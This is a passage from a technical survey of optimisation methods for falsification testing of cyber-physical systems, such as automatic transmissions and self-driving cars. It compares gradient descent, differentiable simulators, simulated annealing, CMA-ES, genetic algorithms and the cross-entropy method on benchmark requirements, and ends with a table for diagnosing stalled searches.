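One is a large failing region. If a fraction $p$ of all inputs cause a failure, random sampling needs $1/p$ simulations on average to find a failure, whatever the shape of the cost. Khandait and colleagues report Part-X estimates of this fraction. For AT2, which limits the engine speed during the first 10 seconds, an estimated 9% to 18% of inputs fail when tools can choose the form of the input. Consistent with this estimate, uniform random sampling needed about eight simulations. For CC2, a requirement on the distance between the last two cars in the line, the estimate is at least 48%.

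Several basins are also harmless to the search if they all end in failures. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) searches for highway scenarios in which a self-driving car breaks formal safe-distance rules. It describes the problem as non-linear and non-convex, but any local minimum with negative robustness is good enough for its purpose. The integrator's two basins are harmless for the same reason, since they end in opposite failures.

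The cost may also fall steadily in one direction. If more throttle and less brake always bring a car closer to breaking its speed limit, the only local minimum is the corner of the box with full throttle and no brake. AT1 is roughly like this. Part-X estimates that at most 0.07% of inputs break it, so a method has to follow the trend to find one.

Hard cases combine a tiny failing region with a cost that leads the search elsewhere or gives it no direction. AT51 can be hard or easy depending on the inputs the tester allows. When the form of the signal is not prescribed and Ψ-TaLiRo joins the signal's control points with smooth curves, Part-X finds no failures and estimates the failing fraction as zero, although random sampling found a failure in one run out of ten. When the competition prescribes inputs that hold a constant value and then jump, between 22% and 59% of inputs fail. The robustness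 still has its plateau at 0.5, but random sampling finds a failure in every run, after about 20 simulations on average.

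## What local descent can do and where it stops

Local descent only moves downhill, so it can't cross a ridge, but within a basin it can reach failures that random sampling would almost never hit. How many simulations it saves depends on how many it takes to estimate the downhill direction.

### Measuring the slope of a black box

The standard method is finite differences. With $d$ inputs, the program simulates the current point $x$, then changes each input in turn by a small amount $\mu$ and simulates again:

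$$g_i = \frac{c(x + \mu u_i) - c(x)}{\mu}$$

Here $u_i$ changes only input $i$. The numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ approximate the gradient, the direction in which the cost function rises fastest, and the search steps the opposite way. Each gradient estimate takes $d+1$ simulations. For AT1 in its ten-number form that is 11, so 1,500 simulations allow 136 steps. At least two of every 11 simulations are wasted on the two throttle settings that come too late to matter.

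The size of $\mu$ matters too. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, give a limit on the error of the estimate. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and each reported cost may be wrong by up to $\delta$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{\mu L}{2} + \frac{2\delta}{\mu}\right)$$

With ten inputs, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the best choice is $\mu = 0.02$, which keeps the error below about 0.06. Making $\mu$ a hundred times smaller raises this bound to about 3.2, because the program then divides small numerical errors by a tiny number.

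Some methods use fewer simulations per step. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest simultaneous perturbation (SPSA), which changes all the inputs at once in a random direction and needs three simulations per step for any $d$. But a single random direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient. For a similar method, Danilova and colleagues describe an upper bound on the number of steps that grows in proportion to $d$. They also cite experiments in which random directions needed more than $d$ evaluations to estimate the gradient to within half its length at least half the time. In these results, the total number of simulations still grows with the number of inputs.

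### Two very different guarantees

Optimisation theory gives descent a strong guarantee, though for a modest goal. Call a point near-stationary if the gradient there is no longer than some small $\eta$. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, state the classical result that gradient descent reaches such a point in at most

$$\frac{2L\Delta}{\eta^2}$$

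steps, where $L$ again limits how fast the gradient changes and $\Delta$ is the height of the starting cost above the lowest possible cost. With $L = 1$, $\Delta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that is 2,000 steps, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. The result assumes a smooth cost and exact gradients. If finite differences supply the gradients, the limit becomes roughly 22,000 simulations for ten inputs and 20 million for ten thousand.

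Carmon and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without further information about the function. Extra processors can run the $d+1$ simulations of one step in parallel, but they may not reduce the number of steps. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) extends the lower bound to parallel methods, but only for functions with at least on the order of $1/\eta^4$ inputs, far more than most falsification problems have.

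A near-stationary point need not have a low objective value. A local minimum where the system does not fail is near-stationary, and so is every point on a plateau, so descent that starts on a plateau stops before taking a step.

Guaranteeing a point close to the global minimum is far more expensive. Nesterov (2012), in *Complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, considers inputs between 0 and 1 and assumes that changing every input by at most $h$ changes the cost by at most $Lh$. Functions with such a limit on their steepness are called Lipschitz. A method that sees only costs and must get within $e$ of the global minimum for every such function needs on the order of

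$$\left(\frac{L}{2e}\right)^d$$

evaluations. With ten inputs and $L/2e = 10$, this is $10^{10}$, or about 317 years at one simulation per second.

The proof uses an opponent who answers every query with a function value of zero. If the box is divided into $p^d$ equal cells and the method makes fewer than $p^d$ queries, at least one cell contains no query. The opponent can put a pit of depth $L/2p$ there without exceeding the limit on steepness or contradicting any earlier answer. A regular grid of points achieves the bound, so no method can do fundamentally better than a grid in the worst case. Danilova and colleagues give a similar construction in which the method also receives derivatives, which don't help because the function is flat everywhere outside the pit.

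Random sampling also covers a large box slowly. In a ten-dimensional unit box, whose diagonal is about 3.2, the formula in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) guarantees with 99% confidence only that every point is within about 2.2 of one of 1,500 uniform samples.

Neither guarantee fits robustness exactly. A gear change or an emergency brake can make the cost jump, which breaks the limit on steepness. The minimum over time also puts kinks in the cost, which breaks the smoothness assumption. In the toy function with a near miss at $x=-1$ and a failure at $x=1.5$, the slope has size 1 or 2 all the way to the bottom of each valley, so the gradient never becomes small during the descent. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) uses Lipschitz functions that are steep everywhere except at their minimum to show that no algorithm can guarantee reaching that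 minimum exactly in a finite number of evaluations.

That doesn't matter to a falsifier, which only needs to find a negative cost. It also has to succeed on only one system, whereas the exponential bound covers every function that satisfies the steepness limit, including flat ones with a single hidden pit. The gear requirements are close to that worst case because their cost has plateaus, but AT1 is far from it because its cost falls steadily towards full throttle.

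### Nine restarts or 136 samples

The toy function shows how much descent can save. Its failing inputs lie between 1.4 and 1.6, which is one thirtieth of the range from $-3$ to $3$. Descent reaches them from any start to the right of the ridge at 0.5, and that part is 5/12 of the range. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

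$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-q)}$$

This gives 9 random restarts of descent or 136 uniform samples. Descent therefore wins if one descent costs fewer than about 15 simulations.

Descent may not save any simulations. Finite differences take two simulations per step in one dimension, and the average start is about 0.8 from its valley floor. With steps of 0.1, a descent takes about eight steps and 16 simulations, so the two methods roughly tie. A search that uses the measured slope to decide how far to move does much better. At $x=3$ the cost is 2.8 and the slope is 2, so a straight line with that slope reaches zero at $x=1.6$. The search uses two simulations to measure the slope and finds the failure with a third, just beyond that point.

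The advantage of descent with restarts over uniform sampling grows quickly with more inputs. Suppose a failure requires five inputs of this kind to be in their failing ranges at once, and descent takes each input to the minimum of the basin it starts in. A random start puts all five in the right basins with probability $(5/12)^5$, or about 1.3%, so a 99% chance of success takes about 365 restarts. A uniform sample hits all five failing ranges with probability $(1/30)^5$, or one in 24.3 million, so sampling needs about 112 million simulations for the same chance of success. Each descent could therefore use 300,000 simulations and the search would still need fewer in total than sampling.

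Even so, the number of restarts has grown from 9 to 365, and with ten inputs it would be about 29,000. Descent makes the target larger, because the search only has to start somewhere in the right basin, but the search also needs exploration to find that basin.

Deshmukh and colleagues combine local search with random restarts in a tool called SITAR. It restricts the inputs to a grid, simulates a limited number of neighbours of the current point and usually moves to the best one. It records the points it has visited so that it doesn't simulate them again. When progress stalls, it restarts from a random point. Its developers advise allowing many local steps before a restart if the cost function is smooth, and fewer if it has jumps or sharp valleys.

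One of their test models selects its operating mode by comparing eight inputs with thresholds. The failure occurs only when each input is in a particular tenth of its range, which has a 1 in $10^8$ chance of happening in a random sample. Small changes that don't cross a threshold don't change the mode, so measuring slopes doesn't show which thresholds to cross. SITAR found the failure in 233 simulations using an uneven grid for these inputs, with values at 0, 10, 90 and 100, and in 2,058 using an even grid. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point, did not find it in 3,000 simulations. The uneven grid included the thresholds, 10 and 90, so the engineers had supplied part of the answer. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that designers usually know such operating conditions.

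### Using the system's equations

Engineers who know a system's equations can calculate the slope without $d$ extra simulations. Testing that uses some knowledge of the internals is often called grey-box testing. In *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) calculate the slope this way for hybrid automata that switch between sets of differential equations.

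The method starts from a simulated run and finds its critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. It then calculates how each input would move the state at that moment, and changes the inputs to bring the state closer to the nearest unsafe point. This must lower the robustness, because the minimum distance over the whole run can't exceed the distance at any one moment. The method calculates the inputs' effects by solving extra equations alongside the simulation. The calculated effects need a correction at each switch, because neighbouring runs switch at slightly different times.

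The method, called functional gradient descent, needs access to the state, the equations and the switching conditions. It also works only among neighbouring runs that pass through the same sequence of modes. In a model of blood-sugar control for diabetic patients, descent alone lowered the robustness from 0.83 to $-0.02$, which broke the requirement.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos combine descent with simulated annealing to reach other mode sequences. Their test case is a vehicle with two off-centre thrusters that must avoid two unsafe areas and reach a goal. They search for inputs that achieve this, which is the same as falsifying the claim that no such inputs exist. The search is over 24 numbers, two for the starting position and 11 for each thruster. They ran each method 150 times, with 100 simulations per run, and started descent whenever annealing found a point with robustness below 2.5.

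| | Annealing alone | Annealing with descent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 4 of 150 | 16 of 150 |
| Success rate among runs that got below 2.5 | 13% | 39% |

Only about 30 of the annealing runs and 41 of the combined runs got below 2.5, calculated by dividing the successes by the rates in the second row. Descent tripled the success rate once the search had found a promising region, but nearly three-quarters of the combined runs never found one. More local steps would not have helped those runs. The comparison counts simulations instead of computing time, and a simulation takes longer when it tracks the effects of all the inputs. The method is therefore most useful when each simulation takes a lot of computing time.

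### Descending on a learned model

If the equations are unknown, a program can learn an approximation and descend on that instead. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, do this with a method called FalConN. It works in a loop:

1. Run the real system once on an input that jumps randomly between its lowest and highest values.
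2. Train a neural ODE, a neural network that predicts how fast the state changes, on all the runs so far.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits data, to turn the network into explicit equations.
4. Give the equations and a smoothed version of the robustness to SNOPT, a local optimiser, which looks for an input that breaks the requirement.
5. Run the real system on that input. If it doesn't fail, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

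The explicit equations give SNOPT exact derivatives and let it take up to 2,000 iterations per round without running the real system. This allows a much finer input. For the longer requirements, FalConN chooses an input value for every 0.2 seconds of a 40-second run, or about 200 values in total. With that many values, a single finite-difference gradient on the real system would take about 201 simulations.

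Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the levitating-magnet benchmark, with ten runs per requirement and at most ten experiments on the real system in each run. It found a violation of the main requirement in all ten runs, after an average of 3.0 experiments. For a version with a looser tolerance, it also found a violation in all ten runs, after an average of 2.4 experiments. For a third requirement, about the magnet's position in the first three seconds, it found a violation in six of the ten runs, with an average of 4.8 experiments.

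The competition tools mostly needed many more simulations than FalConN. On the version with the looser tolerance, the best of them, FReaK, also succeeded in every run, but it averaged 31 simulations when it could choose the form of the input and 534 when the organisers prescribed it. On the main requirement, FReaK needed slightly fewer simulations than FalConN when it could choose the form, averaging 2.0. It also broke the third requirement in every run, but averaged more than 160 simulations.

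The comparison with the prescribed inputs is uneven because FalConN could still choose its own inputs. The magnet is also a single system that doesn't switch modes, and Kötz and colleagues leave systems that do to future work. They report that when FalConN needed more than one round, it was usually because SNOPT had stopped without finding a solution. With a learned model, local steps need almost no new simulations, but the optimiser can still get stuck while searching the model.

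### Derivatives from the simulator itself

A differentiable simulator provides derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Software for automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulation. If $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t)$ is one time step, the effect of an early disturbance $x_1$ on the final state is a product of one-step effects:

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_3}{\partial s_2}\,\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_1}$$

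Working backwards through this product gives the derivative of a single objective with respect to all the inputs, and typically takes a few times as much computation as one simulation. The amount of computation hardly depends on $d$, so the method is most useful for long trajectories with hundreds of disturbances, where finite differences would be impractical.

The program must be differentiable, which rules out many existing simulators and any controller whose code the tester can't see. Conditions and switches also need smooth replacements. *PRISMA* (2026), which fits a simulation to recorded car trips, describes replacing yes-or-no conditions with sigmoids (S-shaped curves that rise gradually from 0 to 1) and choices among several options with a weighted blend. In a falsification problem, a sigmoid would turn an emergency brake that engages at 1.5 seconds into one that engages gradually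 around that time. The smoothed car might crash when the original would not, so a tester has to rerun every candidate on the original simulator.

The derivatives can also be accurate but unhelpful. On a surface as folded as the logistic map's, an exact derivative points to the floor of the valley the search is in and gives no information about the others. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which presents a falsification method, uses a gear requirement as a test case because its flat robustness surface should make gradients ineffective.

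### When exact derivatives mislead

Most of the evidence on simulator gradients comes from robotics, where researchers use them to plan movements or train controllers. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to estimate the slope of a cost averaged over small random changes to the inputs. Averaging smooths out narrow valleys and gives flat regions a slope if some samples land outside them. One estimate averages the simulator's exact derivatives at the sampled points, while the other uses only the sampled costs, as a black-box method would.

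Exact derivatives were better on smooth problems. In one task, the program had to choose 200 forces on a block to push a second block to a target. Exact derivatives gave faster progress when contact between the blocks was soft, modelled as a spring of stiffness 10. The sampled costs did better at a stiffness of 1,000, which is closer to a hard collision. The exact derivatives become very large during a stiff collision, so their average varies widely from one batch of samples to the next.

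Chaos has the same effect. In a simulated double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, gradients computed from exact derivatives became noisier than gradients estimated from sampled costs as the simulation got longer. This is because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive time steps, so factors above 1 compound, just as small early deviations do.

Jumps cause a less visible problem. Suppose the cost is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the sampled derivatives average to zero even though the averaged cost has a slope. The samples are identical, so the estimate looks reliable. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp helps in theory, because a few samples then land on the ramp and have huge derivatives. But suppose the derivative is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise. The true average is 1,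 yet 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

They found the problem in several tasks. When a ball had to clear a wall, the search using exact derivatives stalled in a flat region, while the search using sampled costs found the minimum. In a friction task, the search using exact derivatives progressed faster at first, but its result got much worse when one object slid off the other, because the derivatives contained no information about the edge.

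Later work confirms the problem with contact. In experiments with simulated contact, *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found that the variance of the exact-derivative estimate grows exponentially after contact. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) states that exact gradients typically vary far less than estimates from sampled costs while the simulation is smooth, but vary widely once contact is stiff enough to be realistic.

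It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from hidden bias. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) and again found misleading derivatives near collisions and friction thresholds. They then trained controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than in earlier work. In these experiments, visible noise was the main problem. The best results came from mixing the two estimates at every time step and giving more weight to whichever varied less. On the hopping robot, exact derivatives alone did worse than sampled costs alone.

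This simple weighting fails when there is hidden bias, because a batch of identical zeros appears to have no noise. Onoda and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of whether the derivatives vary as much as the costs imply they should. If they don't, the program uses only the sampled costs.

In falsification, unlike in these tasks, a tester can usually end the simulation at the first collision, so the physics of the crash need not enter the derivatives. But tyre friction, gear changes and emergency manoeuvres still affect the derivatives, and many failures depend on them. If the tester checks each candidate on the original simulator, a misleading gradient can't produce a false counterexample, but it can keep the search in the wrong basin until the budget runs out.

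## Global optimisers that move by sampling

Sampling-based global optimisers use the costs of past simulations to decide where to sample next, whereas restarting descent from random points usually carries nothing over from one descent to the next. Each of these optimisers also has some way to leave a basin that contains no failure. They don't measure slopes, so they still work where the cost has kinks or jumps.

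Researchers first applied most of these methods to falsification before 2020, and several remain in use. *D4+* (2025), a paper on finding adversarial driving manoeuvres, lists simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method among the usual optimisers, along with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to past runs. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) names Breach and PSY-TaLiRo as the most mentioned falsification tools. Breach is a MATLAB toolbox that offers Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES. PSY-TaLiRo (also written Ψ-TaLiRo) is a Python counterpart to S-TaLiRo, an older MATLAB toolbox built around annealing and other random searches. *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021), by Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, describes a modular design that lets users substitute their own optimiser.

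### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is a random walk that sometimes goes uphill. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, and Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used robustness to guide such a walk through a system's inputs. At each step, the program proposes a disturbance trajectory near the current one and simulates it. It always moves to the new trajectory if the cost is lower. If the cost is higher by $\Delta$, it moves with probability

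$$e^{-b\Delta}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. The setting $b$ is the inverse of the "temperature". The program usually starts with a small $b$, which allows many uphill moves, and raises it over time until the walk behaves almost like descent.

In the toy function with a near miss at $x=-1$ and a failure around $x=1.5$, the ridge is 1.5 higher than the near miss. The walk accepts a rise of 1.5 about 22% of the time at $b=1$, but only 0.06% of the time at $b=5$. Smaller steps don't help, because ten rises of 0.15 have the same combined probability of acceptance as one rise of 1.5, and the program must also propose an uphill step ten times. A long jump can avoid the climb. The function is lower everywhere between 1.25 and 1.75 than at the near miss, so the walk accepts a jump to any point in that range whatever the value of $b$.

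The right $b$ depends on the units of the cost. A ridge that is 1.5 high in revolutions per second is 90 high in revolutions per minute, and at $b=1$ the probability of accepting a rise of 90 is about $10^{-39}$. A value of $b$ that works for one requirement can therefore turn the search into plain descent on another.

The program also needs a rule for proposing new trajectories. A common choice is a Gaussian distribution around the current point, with a width that the program adjusts according to how many proposals it accepts. This works poorly near the edge of the box, because many proposals fall outside the input limits. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative called hit-and-run, which keeps every proposal inside the limits:

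1. Choose a random direction from the current point.
2. Find how far the search can go in that direction, forwards and backwards, before an input reaches a limit.
3. Choose a random point on that stretch, and simulate it.

In hit-and-run, one input near its limit can restrict how far all the others move. Suppose the throttle is at 99 out of 100, the brake is at 100 out of 325, and the chosen direction raises both equally. The throttle reaches its limit after one unit, so the brake can also rise by only one unit, although it has room for 225. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that removes this restriction by choosing a separate distance for each input. Aerts and colleagues, who proposed this variant, also nest the annealing search inside a second one. The outer search chooses the number of time points in the disturbance trajectory, and the inner search looks for the lowest objective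 value with that number. This helps when a failure needs inputs that change faster than the original control points allow.

Annealing suits problems with many shallow local minima and simulations that run fairly quickly. Its main weakness is that it ignores everything it has simulated except the current point when choosing where to sample next. *Part-X* (2021) calls hit-and-run sampling "myopic" because past results don't affect where it samples next. That is slightly too harsh for annealing, since its current point depends on past costs. *Part-X* also notes that methods that use more of their past results have many settings that are hard to choose. Testers may leave the settings alone. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP Falsification results*, ran annealing and the cross-entropy method with S-TaLiRo's default settings and expected tuning to improve the results.

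### Nelder-Mead with restarts

The Nelder-Mead method keeps a simplex, a set of $d+1$ points for $d$ inputs, and repeatedly replaces the worst one. With two inputs, the simplex is a triangle. Suppose its corners are $(0,0)$ with cost 9, $(2,0)$ with cost 5 and $(0,2)$ with cost 4. The midpoint of the two better corners is $(1,1)$, so the method reflects the worst corner through it and simulates $(2,2)$. If the cost at $(2,2)$ is below 4, the method goes further in the same direction and tries $(3,3)$. If the cost at $(2,2)$ is above 9, it tries a point closer in, such as $(0.5,0.5)$. If that fails too, it shrinks the whole triangle towards the best corner.

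After the first $d+1$ simulations, most Nelder-Mead moves take only one or two more. With ten inputs, a finite-difference gradient takes 11 simulations per step, so Nelder-Mead can make several moves in the same number of simulations. But it is mainly a local method. A large simplex can straddle a ridge and move across it, while a small one converges to the nearest local minimum.

The globalised version therefore adds restarts. When the simplex has become very small or stopped improving, the program draws several random candidates for the next starting point. It estimates how densely the search has covered the area around each candidate and restarts from the one in the least explored area. This spreads the starting points more evenly than purely random restarts, which may return to the same basin several times. The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because almost every point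 is then far from all the others.

Ramezani (2022) notes in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that Nelder-Mead has been Breach's default optimiser. Nelder-Mead has few settings, mainly the size of the first simplex and the rule for restarting, so it is a reasonable first choice when there are few inputs and the objective changes steadily between jumps.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, replaces the simplex with a cloud of samples that changes its position, size and shape. The cloud is a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$:

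$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ \sigma^2 C)$$

The covariance matrix determines how far the cloud stretches in each direction. In each round, called a generation, the program does the following:

1. Draw a population of trajectories from the Gaussian and simulate them.
2. Rank them by cost.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best ones, with the most weight on the very best.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions in which good samples lay.
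5. Increase the step size if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

The covariance matters when the effect of one input depends on others. If a car goes faster only when the throttle is high at three control points in a row, the cloud of samples gradually stretches in the direction that raises all three. A search that varied one input at a time would take longer to find this pattern.

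The cloud can cross a ridge if some of its samples land on the far side. If its mean is at the near miss in the toy function and its standard deviation is 1.5, about 3% of the samples land between 1.25 and 1.75, where the cost is lower than at the near miss. A generation of ten samples has a 29% chance of including at least one of these. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.3, the same stretch begins 7.5 standard deviations away and the search will practically never reach it. The initial step size is therefore one of the most important settings, and testers often set it to a large fraction of the input range.

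Once the cloud has shrunk into the wrong basin, the usual remedy is to restart with a larger population, often twice the previous size. More samples per generation make the search respond to the overall trend of the cost function instead of small dips. Restarting can take many simulations. A common default for ten inputs is 10 samples per generation. If each run lasts 50 generations, the first two runs use 500 and 1,000 simulations, so a search limited to 1,500 ends before the population reaches 40.

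CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the samples, so multiplying the cost by 1,000 or replacing the robustness $\rho$ with $-e^{-\rho}$ doesn't affect the search, since both preserve the order. Annealing would need a new $b$ in both cases. But ranking doesn't solve the scale problem inside a formula, because changing one signal's units can change which of two runs scores lower. Ranking also doesn't help on a plateau, where all the samples tie. This stopped CMA-ES in Ernst and Fejlek's gear experiment.

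*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* uses CMA-ES to search for changes to a system's own parameters that would lead to a violation. For each candidate change, it runs a separate falsification search over the inputs. The paper notes that this inner search may not reliably find the lowest robustness. When it doesn't, the outer search can classify a dangerous change as safe, however well CMA-ES works.

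### Genetic algorithms and ant colonies

A genetic algorithm also keeps a population, but it makes new trajectories by combining old ones. It selects parents with low costs, joins parts of them (crossover) and randomly changes the results (mutation). Corso and colleagues describe an early genetic algorithm for embedded controllers that stored continuous inputs as real numbers and discrete ones as binary codes. Its crossover either joined segments from two parents or took a weighted average of them.

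The choice between joining and averaging two parents can decide whether the search finds a failure. In Ernst and Fejlek's integrator example, a failure requires the output to go both above 6 and below $-6$, in either order. Suppose the first parent raises the output at full rate for 10 seconds and then holds it steady, while the second holds it at zero for 10 seconds and then lowers it at full rate for 20. Both have robustness $+6$. Joining the first 10 seconds of the first parent to the last 20 seconds of the second takes the output up to 10 and then down to $-10$, which is a failure with robustness $-4$. Averaging the two parents takes the output only to 5 and then $-5$, with robustness $+1$.

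In this example, an input that does nothing also scores $+6$, so selection does not favour the two useful parents over it. Crossover works best when each half of a failure lowers the cost by itself. It can also disrupt a failure that depends on precise timing across the join.

Mutation is the main way for the population to leave a basin after its members have become alike. Testers have to choose the mutation rate, the population size and how strongly selection favours the best individuals. Genetic algorithms have no general guarantee of convergence, but Corso and colleagues note that they can be effective with very large input spaces, and cite their successful use on collision avoidance among several aircraft. Genetic algorithms also handle inputs that are hard to represent as a list of numbers. Corso and Kochenderfer used genetic programming, which evolves tree-shaped expressions, to search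 for short logical descriptions of disturbances that cause failures. They scored each description by the average objective value of the trajectories that satisfy it. An engineer learns more from a description such as "the brake stays high until the throttle rises" than from a single list of settings.

Ant-colony search treats a disturbance trajectory as a path through time. The program divides the input range at each time step into equal cells, and a simulated ant picks one cell per step, with a higher probability for cells that hold more "pheromone". The program then chooses a random value within each picked cell, simulates the whole trajectory, and adds pheromone to those cells if the objective value is low. Cells with little pheromone still have some chance of being picked, so later ants can leave a well-used path. Deshmukh and colleagues list the method among S-TaLiRo's optimisers, but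 it appears little in recent work. It suits problems where good choices at different times combine easily. If high throttle helps only after low throttle, pheromone on individual cells captures that relationship poorly.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method comes from the estimation of rare-event probabilities. The ideal distribution for sampling failures would contain only disturbances that cause them, in proportion to their probability:

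$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x) < \epsilon\}$$

Sampling from $q^*$ requires knowing where the failures are, so the method instead looks for the closest distribution in a simple family, usually Gaussians. It measures closeness by cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. Few or no early samples fail, so the method first targets the samples with the lowest costs and works towards failures from there.

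Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, applied the idea to falsification because uniform sampling is often inefficient and testers rarely know a better distribution in advance. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, describes the basic loop. The program draws samples from the current distribution, simulates them and keeps the best few, called the elites. For a Gaussian, it then sets the new mean and covariance to those of the $n$ elites:

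$$\mu' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu')(x_i-\mu')^\top$$

It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The user chooses the initial distribution, the number of samples per round and the number of elites.

This update can shrink the distribution too quickly. Suppose the function being minimised falls steadily in one direction, the program keeps the best half of a large number of samples, and the initial standard deviation is 1. In the first round, the mean moves by 0.80 and the standard deviation drops to 0.60. Each later move is 0.60 times as long as the one before, so all the moves add up to about 2.0. The search therefore stalls about two initial standard deviations from where it started, although the function is still falling. CMA-ES largely avoids this by measuring the spread of good samples around the old mean instead of the new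 one, and by adjusting its step size separately.

A single Gaussian also tends to collapse onto one failure mode. The integrator can fail by going up first or by going down first, but the midpoint between two mirror-image failures is safe, so a Gaussian that covers both failures draws many of its samples from the safe region between them. If one round happens to produce more elites of one kind, the mean moves towards that kind and the next round produces even more. This does little harm if any counterexample will do, but it is a serious problem when searching for the most likely failure or estimating the total failure probability, because the search may never sample the other mode.

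Moss developed two variants of the cross-entropy method for functions that have many local minima and can be evaluated only a few times. The surrogate variant fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the results of all past samples, elite or not. It then draws ten times as many samples, scores them on the model, and adds the best to the elites. It also runs a short cross-entropy search on the model around each real elite. The mixture variant does the same but uses several Gaussians, initially one around each real elite, so that it can search several basins at once.

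He tested them on an artificial two-input function with 49 components, which create many local minima and one global minimum. The distances below are from the best point each method found to the global minimum, averaged over 50 random seeds.

| Starting distribution and budget | Standard | Surrogate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the minimum, 100 evaluations | 23.5 | 12.2 | 16.9 |
| Centred far away, 100 evaluations | 138.9 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
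| Centred on the minimum, 50 evaluations | 43.1 | 17.2 | 22.2 |

In the second test, the starting distribution was centred 70.7 from the minimum, and the standard method's best points were on average further away than that. Both variants did much better. The surrogate variant came first and the mixture variant second in all three tests, although Moss had expected the mixture variant to be especially useful with many competing minima. He also tried using more of the evaluations in early rounds, but splitting them equally across rounds worked better.

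In the first test, the extra modelling took 1.5 seconds for the surrogate variant and 9.2 seconds for the mixture variant, against 0.03 seconds for the standard method. The difference hardly matters if each simulation takes a minute. However, the test function is a sum of smooth bumps, which suits a smooth statistical model. A robustness function with jumps and plateaus would be harder to fit, and modelling ten control points would take far more data than modelling two inputs.

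### Signs of trouble in the run log

The lowest objective value found so far often stops falling for long stretches, even in a search that later succeeds. The log also needs to record how widely the search is sampling, to show whether it is still exploring.

| Method | What the log shows | Usual cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Almost no accepted moves, and the same positive cost for hundreds of simulations | $b$ is too high for the ridges | Lower $b$ or allow longer jumps |
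| Simulated annealing | Almost every move accepted, with no downward trend | $b$ is too low, or the cost is flat | Raise $b$, or change the objective if the costs are identical |
| Nelder-Mead | A tiny simplex with nearly equal positive costs | Local minimum or plateau | Restart elsewhere with a larger simplex |
| CMA-ES | Step size near zero and best cost still positive | The cloud has settled in one basin | Restart with a larger population |
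| CMA-ES | Equal costs throughout a generation | Plateau | Change the objective or widen the cloud |
| Genetic algorithm | Average cost close to the best cost, and nearly identical individuals | Loss of variety | Increase mutation or add random individuals |
| Cross-entropy | All standard deviations shrink within a few rounds | Too few samples or too narrow a start | Set a minimum spread or use several Gaussians |
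| Ant colony | Nearly every path uses the same cells | Pheromone has built up too fast | Reduce old pheromone or add random paths |

If a cross-entropy search or CMA-ES has already found failures, it is normal for its sampling distribution to shrink. The search will then mostly return variations on the same counterexample, so a tester who wants other failure modes should restart it from a different place.

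### Searching widely, then locally

Another approach is to use one search to look for promising regions and a second to explore each region in detail. Yaghoubi and Fainekos did this by combining annealing with descent. Two other schemes need only the simulator's outputs.

SITAR, the grid-based local search by Deshmukh and colleagues, can leave a basin in two ways besides random restarts. It occasionally moves to a neighbour that is not the best, as annealing does. It can also refine the grid, for example by adding a time point in the middle of the largest gap between existing ones. The search can therefore begin with a few coarse choices and add detail only if it finds no failure.

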